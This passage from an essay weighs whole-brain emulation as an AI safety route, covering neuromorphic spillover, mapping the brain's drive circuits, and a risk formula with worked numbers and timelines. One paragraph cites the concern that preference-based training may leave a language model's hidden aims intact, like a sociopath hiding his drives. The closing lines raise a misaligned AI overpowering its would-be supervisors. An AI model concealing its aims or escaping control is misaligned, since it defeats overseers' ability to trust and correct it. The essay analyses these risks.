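Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation, has a similar concern. He wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before an accurate one. Even before a crude emulation exists, he expects the research to contribute to neuromorphic AI, which uses ideas from the brain without copying anyone. 80,000 Hours reports that he considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds of AI.

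Researchers could try to prevent the spillover by working in secret, but a project involving many laboratories over many years would probably leak. They could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. They could also model only fast electrical signals and leave out learning, but the essay suggests that a copy that couldn't learn would be about as useful as a modern language model.

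A reader of the essay proposed emulating flies first, then mice and small primates, arguing that an emulated mouse would never threaten anyone. The author replied that another group could take the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it. The reader also pointed out that AI companies are making rapid progress without emulating brains. The author answered that the plan to save the world with emulations assumes they would have abilities that AI lacks, so the researchers would have to put those abilities into a computer before they finished.

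That answer works well against people who value copies for their intelligence, but less well against those who value them for their conscience, because a copy could be worth having as a supervisor even if it could do nothing that AI can't. There is also little sign of harm so far. The essay concedes that not much has passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to emulation's limited progress. According to the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. A much larger programme that came close to succeeding could have a much larger effect.

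### Mapping the circuits behind kindness

Byrnes accepts the essay's main point about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. But he defends mapping the brain's wiring, because he thinks the map would reveal more about human motives than about human intelligence.

Byrnes theorizes that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning systems, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives, such as hunger and loneliness. A map of the cortex would mostly show what one brain had learned, and little about how it learned. Neuroscientists have already studied the cortex intensively, but they have neglected most of the circuits for drives. Byrnes describes hundreds of these circuits, each with its own structure. In a comment on the essay, he estimates that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers describe about ten a year.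 At that rate, describing them all would take centuries.

An AI designer who knew how these circuits make people care about one another might be able to build something similar into a machine. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* makes the same argument. Developers now train language models partly by rewarding answers that people like, which may leave a model's hidden aims unchanged. IFP compares this to a sociopath who learns to hide his drives.

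This approach would reproduce human kindness without copying any particular person. Designers could try to leave out jealousy and the desire for status, although in people these may share brain circuits with affection. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so designers would need data from humans. Knowing what makes people compassionate would also help anyone who wanted to build a machine without compassion.

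The essay remains sceptical. A published wiring diagram would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and AI researchers have often claimed that better safety justified a little extra progress, with bad results. Byrnes thinks that this history justifies suspicion but that each proposal should still be considered. He seems right that a wiring map alone is less dangerous than a model of how the brain learns, but his case depends on a sharp division between learning and drives, which he presents as his own theory.

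### Two dangerous transitions

Even a successful emulation project might not prevent AGI. 80,000 Hours points out that other forms of AI could be more intelligent than emulations, so people might still build them. Society would then have to survive the arrival of copied minds and, later, of AI.

Let a be the chance that going straight to AGI ends in disaster. If emulation comes first, let e be the chance that it causes a disaster itself, and let a′ be the chance that AGI causes one afterwards. Emulation first is the safer order if

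(1 − e)(1 − a′) > 1 − a.

Suppose that a is 20% and e is 5%. For developing emulation first to be safer, the copies must bring the later risk from AGI below about 15.8%, because 0.80/0.95 is about 0.842. If e is 15% instead, they must bring it below about 5.9%. If a and e are both 5%, developing emulation first can't be safer, even if the copies remove the later risk completely.

This helps explain why *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition less risky but that its overall effect is unclear, because a second transition would follow. Promoting emulation looks better to people who are pessimistic about controlling AI. If the risk from building AI directly (a) is 50% and the risk from the emulation transition (e) is 5%, copies need only reduce the later risk to about 47% for the two routes to be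 equally risky.

Inherited flaws affect both new terms. Cruel or corruptible copies would raise e, while honest and capable ones would lower a′ because they could work on alignment and refuse to take part in a race. The formula leaves out the risk that the project is never finished. Suppose a finished emulation would lower the total risk by ten percentage points and an abandoned project would raise it by one. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 9%.

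### Which is likely to come first?

Recent progress in AI makes it unlikely that copies will arrive before AGI. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, and even that one would probably be too generic to reproduce a trusted person's character.

AI will also speed up brain research. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the further progress in mapping the brain's wiring and to allow sophisticated simulations of neural circuits. But this will help emulation most once AI is already very capable, and much of the remaining work is physical. According to the memo, scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a cautious laboratory would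 emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. Even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, according to the memo.

Byrnes gives another reason to expect AGI before emulations. Anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it probably understands it well enough to build a brain-like AI, which is easier because it doesn't have to match a particular person. If complete wiring diagrams of human brains already existed by then, he thinks the two could arrive at nearly the same time, and with great secrecy and luck, only emulations might exist for a few years.

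Without that luck, the trusted-copy plan needs an international pause in AI development that lasts until copies are ready. The memo gives a 10% chance that copies would be useful for safety and, if they would be, a 10% chance that governments would agree to a pause. Based on these and other rough guesses, it estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million. Someone who thought a long pause was likely would estimate a much larger reduction.

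Copies that arrived after AGI could not supervise its creation. If the AI was aligned, it might be able to provide the law enforcement that Dearnaley considers necessary, and the copies' flaws would matter much less. If it was misaligned, even a perfectly honest copy would start with far less power than the AI it was supposed to control.
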